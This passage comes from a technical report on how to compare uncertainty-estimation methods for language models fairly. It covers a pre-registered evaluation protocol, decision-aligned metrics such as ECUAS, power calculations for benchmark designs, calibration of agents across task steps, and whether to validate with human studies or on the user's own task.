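The mix of methods also affects how stable a ranking looks. Suppose a comparison includes ten good methods and ten bad ones. The good methods always rank above the bad ones, but the order within each group is random on every panel. Of the 190 pairs, the 100 that match a good method with a bad one never change order, and the other 90 are ordered at random. Tau between panels averages 0.53, even though the rankings don't help anyone choose among the good methods.

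## What a trustworthy comparison requires

Many of the misleading reversals described so far come from choices that researchers could have fixed or checked in advance. The protocol below lists those choices in order. Researchers should write them down before seeing any results, because a labeller or metric chosen afterwards can favour a particular method.

### The protocol

1. Name the decision and the kind of error. A system may use the scores to withhold answers, send them to a reviewer or stop an agent before it acts. The study must also say whether a refusal, an answer to an unclear question or a true but unsupported statement counts as an error. Without these definitions, two studies can report opposite rankings only because they tested different things.

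2. Have several models answer several kinds of task, with every model answering every task. Otherwise a general claim may rest on trivia questions and one model. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, reviewed 40 papers that proposed uncertainty methods and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of them used. Seventeen benchmarks tested question answering or common sense, 15 were multiple choice, and only one deliberately included ambiguity. In one large collection of real conversations with language models, factual questions made up just 6.3% of requests.

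3. Score the same answers with every method, so that no method gains from an easier set of mistakes. Li and colleagues store each answer, its extra samples, its token probabilities and its hidden states, and each method reads only the parts it needs. Methods that write their own answers belong in a separate table that also gives accuracy.

4. Use exact checks where they exist and human-validated judges elsewhere. Li and colleagues had a language model label programs from HumanEval and MBPP, although both datasets come with automated tests. On tasks that need a judge, people should mark a random sample from every panel. The study can then check whether the judge makes more mistakes on long answers than on short ones, a bias that averaging several judges may not remove.

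5. Include answer length as a baseline. If a method can't beat a count of tokens, its AUROC may come entirely from length. For agents, which work through a task in many steps, the step number is a similar baseline.

6. Tune and rescale on separate data. Agnimo and colleagues kept 1,000 questions per dataset for methods that need fitting. Every method should also get the same labelled questions and a similar amount of tuning, or a carefully tuned new method will beat rivals left at their defaults.

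7. Report discrimination, calibration and a metric based on decisions. A single metric can hide a method that orders answers well but states useless probabilities, or one that does the opposite.

8. Match cost. Li and colleagues report the time needed to score 100 answers, including the time spent generating samples and training classifiers. Without such a figure, a method can win by using ten times as much computation.

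9. Publish the score and label for every question. Other researchers can then change the labeller, the metric or the treatment of refusals without running the models again. They can also spot a reversed sign, which a table of averages may hide.

10. Give a range of possible ranks for each method, so that readers don't mistake a near-tie for a win.

11. Test the winner on a model and a task that played no part in choosing it. Devic and colleagues found that only 10 of the 19 papers on methods fitted to data had tested them on data unlike the fitting data.

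### Choosing a metric based on decisions

In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) asked which metrics rank predictions in the same order as the losses that result from using them. They considered yes-or-no decisions in which a user acts if the predicted probability passes a cut-off, which is set by how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

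Some metrics, including the Brier score, are the average loss over a range of cases that differ in how serious each kind of mistake is. Accuracy assumes that both kinds are equally serious, and logarithmic loss puts very heavy weight on cases where one kind is almost harmless. Schneider and colleagues proved that ECE and ranking metrics don't correspond to any weighting of these cases. Unlike the loss from one decision, the effect of one confidence value on ECE depends on the other answers.

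Their remedy is to average the loss over the penalties for errors that users are likely to face. Suppose a hospital considers a wrong answer 5 to 20 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It should then show an answer only if the model's confidence is above a cut-off between 0.83 and 0.95, and the metric would average the losses over that range.

The proof assumes that users take the confidence at face value, so it doesn't count against AUROC when a developer will set the cut-off using labelled answers.

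Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS$_n$*, designed a metric for the answer and the uncertainty score together. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting any answer costs a smaller amount. The metric averages over possible rejection costs, with a setting n that determines their weights. For open-ended questions and an uncertainty u between 0 and 1, each answer costs:

| Setting | Right answer | Wrong answer |
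|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | u | u − log u |
| n = 1 | u² | u² + 2(1 − u) |

With n = 1, the average is exactly the Brier score plus the share of wrong answers, so it ranks methods the same way the Brier score does when they all score the same answers. If methods generate their own answers, the average also penalises methods that give more wrong answers, which AUROC doesn't.

Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. A wrong answer with an uncertainty of 0.01 then receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.0 when n = 1. But a single wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% would make the average penalty infinite, so self-reported confidence needs rescaling before it is scored.

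### One design in numbers

Suppose a team compares eight methods and answer length on six tasks and four open models, with one panel for each of the 24 pairs of task and model. The tasks are maths problems, programming, short factual questions, questions with several right answers, summaries of a supplied document, and questions about things that do not exist. Each panel has 1,000 test questions and 300 for tuning. The models write 31,200 answers in total, plus ten extra samples for each answer, which adds 312,000.

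Programs can check the maths and programming answers. In the other 16 panels, four judges label every answer, which takes 83,200 short judgements. Two people also mark 100 answers from each of these panels, which takes about 53 hours of work in total at a minute per mark.

The number of wrong answers determines how small a gap between methods each panel can detect. The table assumes AUROCs of about 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' AUROC estimates, so the gap has the same standard error as a single AUROC. The last column gives the smallest true gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

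| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.11 |

With 300 wrong answers, a panel can detect a gap of 0.05 between two methods chosen in advance. Testing all 36 pairs of the nine methods, with a correction for the number of tests, raises the smallest detectable gap to about 0.07. If judges flip 5% of labels at random, measured gaps shrink by 13%, so the smallest detectable true gap for a single pair rises from 0.05 to nearly 0.06. A pilot with 100 questions per panel would show which panels need harder questions because the models make too few mistakes.

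A claim about tasks in general needs much larger gaps between methods, because each task counts as only one observation. For each task, the team averages each method's AUROC over the four models, then measures how much the gap between two methods varies across tasks. In the averages Agnimo and colleagues published for their four tasks, the standard deviation of this gap is 0.04 for CCP and sequence probability, and 0.11 for CCP and AttentionScore.

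If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.08 across tasks, six tasks are enough to detect an average gap of about 0.11, provided the two methods are chosen in advance. When all 36 pairs are compared, the smallest detectable gap is above 0.2, so the design could establish only very large differences. Doubling the number of questions per task would barely help, since most of the variation comes from the tasks. Spreading the same questions over 12 tasks, with 500 in each panel, would lower the smallest detectable gap for one pair from 0.11 to about 0.07. Even then, the result would apply only to the four models tested.

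The final test needs a seventh task and a fifth model, because the team picked the apparent winner for doing well on the first six tasks. Even if all nine scores had the same average AUROC over every possible task, the apparent winner's AUROC on those six would be about 0.03 too high on average, given the variation assumed above. A new task removes this advantage, although testing on one new task and model can only show whether the method still works there.

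### What existing proposals supply

No published comparison covers every step. The main ones supply different parts:

| Comparison or toolkit | Supplies | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LM-Polygraph | shared code for many methods, several task types | tests like RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal in its 2024 benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | shared answers and samples, 17 datasets, separate training data, cost | exact checks for code, a length baseline, error bars in the main results |
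| Agnimo and colleagues | length baseline, separate fitting data, paired intervals, three kinds of metric | classifiers trained on hidden states, recent models, matched cost |
| *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* | exact checks, several judges, length baseline | calibration |

A team could combine much of this using existing methods. It could store answers as Li and colleagues do, compute the formulas with LM-Polygraph and check the programs with automated tests. Its results table could follow that of Ou and colleagues, which shows seven metrics side by side with a margin of error for each figure.

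A comparison of methods for agents also needs to test confidence in the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't give calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and its calibrated confidence in each is 90%. The chance that both steps are right is 81% if the mistakes are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 80% if they never do.

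Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several checkpoints during a task. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the checkpoints could hide overconfidence late in a task. For example, an agent might always state 80% confidence that it will finish successfully. If it succeeds in 90% of the tasks checked early and 70% of an equal number checked late, its pooled success rate is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

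### Should a comparison measure benefit to people?

Devic and colleagues argue that comparisons usually measure the wrong outcome. Most uncertainty estimation methods are meant to help people decide when to trust a model, yet few studies check whether the scores improve those decisions. They propose comparing three groups of people, who work with the model's advice and its uncertainty, with the advice alone, or with no advice. A method is useful if the first group does better than the other two.

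Good calibration doesn't guarantee that people will do better with a model's advice. Devic and colleagues cite a study of an earlier kind of model in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. They also found that only two of the 22 benchmarks they examined, both built from real Google searches, used realistic questions that people find hard. None of the 22 involved decisions that could cause harm.

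Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran the kind of study that Devic and colleagues want. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions each and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

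Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and scores for reasoning steps also led them to check less elsewhere. No display reliably improved accuracy. These results support the argument that a score's effect on people should be tested separately, but they can't be used to rank the underlying methods because each display used a different method and design.

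*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues the opposite, although it doesn't mention Devic and colleagues. The paper points out that autonomous agents increasingly act on a model's output without any person reading it. It also argues that most benchmarks already have the confidence scores and correctness labels that calibration metrics need. It reviewed reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Researchers could start reporting calibration results now while they study the harder cases.

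Part of the disagreement is about who uses the scores. Devic and colleagues explicitly exclude autonomous agents from their argument, and a study of human judgement would be of little use for a program that stops at a fixed cut-off. When people read the scores, the case for human studies is strong.

Devic and colleagues also answer the objection that simple benchmarks should come first. They say that research on explaining AI decisions began that way, and researchers later found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. They answer the objection that human studies cost too much by saying that a bad deployment costs more, and give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that performed poorly in use and lost clinicians' trust.

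That example is a good reason to test a system before deploying it, but human studies are impractical for ranking dozens of methods. With 192 people in four equal groups, each group gives 384 answers. If accuracy is about 60%, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more, even if all the answers were independent. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 1,200 people per group. It makes sense to use benchmarks to narrow the field to two or three methods, then test those with their intended users.

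### Universal rankings or local validation?

A universal ranking may be the wrong goal if the best method changes with the task. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method by validating it on their own task, within their budget and access to the model. Their results support this, since rankings on one task barely predicted rankings on another.

Shared comparisons are still worth doing because they can identify methods that fail almost everywhere, such as the density methods, and show how much results vary between tasks. Once a team has published its answers, samples and hidden states, another team can also test a new method without generating the 312,000 samples again. But a shared comparison should give users a short list of methods to try, with results for each type of task, instead of a single winner.

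Local validation is also difficult because the people doing it often have no labels. A company may have thousands of answers from its system but no reference answers, and marking the system's answers may require a doctor or a lawyer. Corrections from the system's users are easier to get, but they cover only the answers that someone checked, and people are less likely to check an answer that sounds confident.

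Some tests don't use correctness labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled some of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty rose as more words were shuffled. They also tested whether methods gave higher scores to unanswerable questions. These tests can reveal a broken method, but they are poor substitutes for labels when choosing between working ones. Dividing by length hurt in nearly every other test they ran but helped with the shuffled passages, so a team that relied on shuffling could choose the wrong formula.

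Using an LLM judge without human checks has a similar weakness, because the judge may make the same mistakes as the model. If the team can collect only a few labels, it should have people grade a random sample of the model's real answers.

### What a few hundred labelled answers can do

With 400 labelled answers, a small team can choose a reasonable method but can't rank the methods precisely. It should first limit the candidates. In the Agnimo panels, sequence probability, CCP and CocoaMSP ordered answers similarly, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.78, so trying all three at first would add little. Eccentricity, an agreement method, was only weakly related to them. A good short list would be sequence probability, one agreement method, stated confidence and answer length. If the model returns only text, the team would have to drop sequence probability.

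The team can use 300 of the answers to choose the method and the cut-off, and keep the other 100 for a final check. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the 300 include 75 errors. Under the same assumptions as the larger design, the gap between two methods has a standard error of 0.035, so the team could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more.

Choosing a method takes less evidence than proving that it is better. If one method's true AUROC is 0.03 higher, a team will still pick it about 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time the team loses 0.03, which averages to only 0.006 across all choices. If the gap is 0.10, the team will almost never choose wrongly. When two methods are nearly level, the team can choose the cheaper one.

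The team should choose the cut-off based on its own costs. For each possible cut-off, it adds the cost of the wrong answers shown to the cost of the answers referred to a person, and picks the cut-off with the lowest total. It then applies that cut-off to the remaining 100 answers. If the system shows 60 of them and three are wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. That estimate may be good enough for a search assistant, but a hospital would need many more labels before relying on it.

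Methods are harder to compare when errors are rare. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a random sample of 400 contains about 20 errors. The team can find more by labelling a larger share of the answers that at least one candidate method flags as doubtful. Suppose the methods flag 2,000 of 10,000 answers, and 15% of the flagged answers and 2.5% of the rest are wrong. Labelling 200 random answers from each group would find about 35 errors.

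The team must then weight the labels to match the full set. Each label from the flagged group stands for 10 answers, and each label from the unflagged group stands for 40. The five errors from the unflagged group therefore carry 40% of the total weight given to errors, so the estimate of how many errors all the methods miss is still very uncertain.

Updating the model can change which method works best and which cut-off is right. After an update, the team should label a fresh sample of answers and repeat the comparison, including the methods that performed worse the first time.
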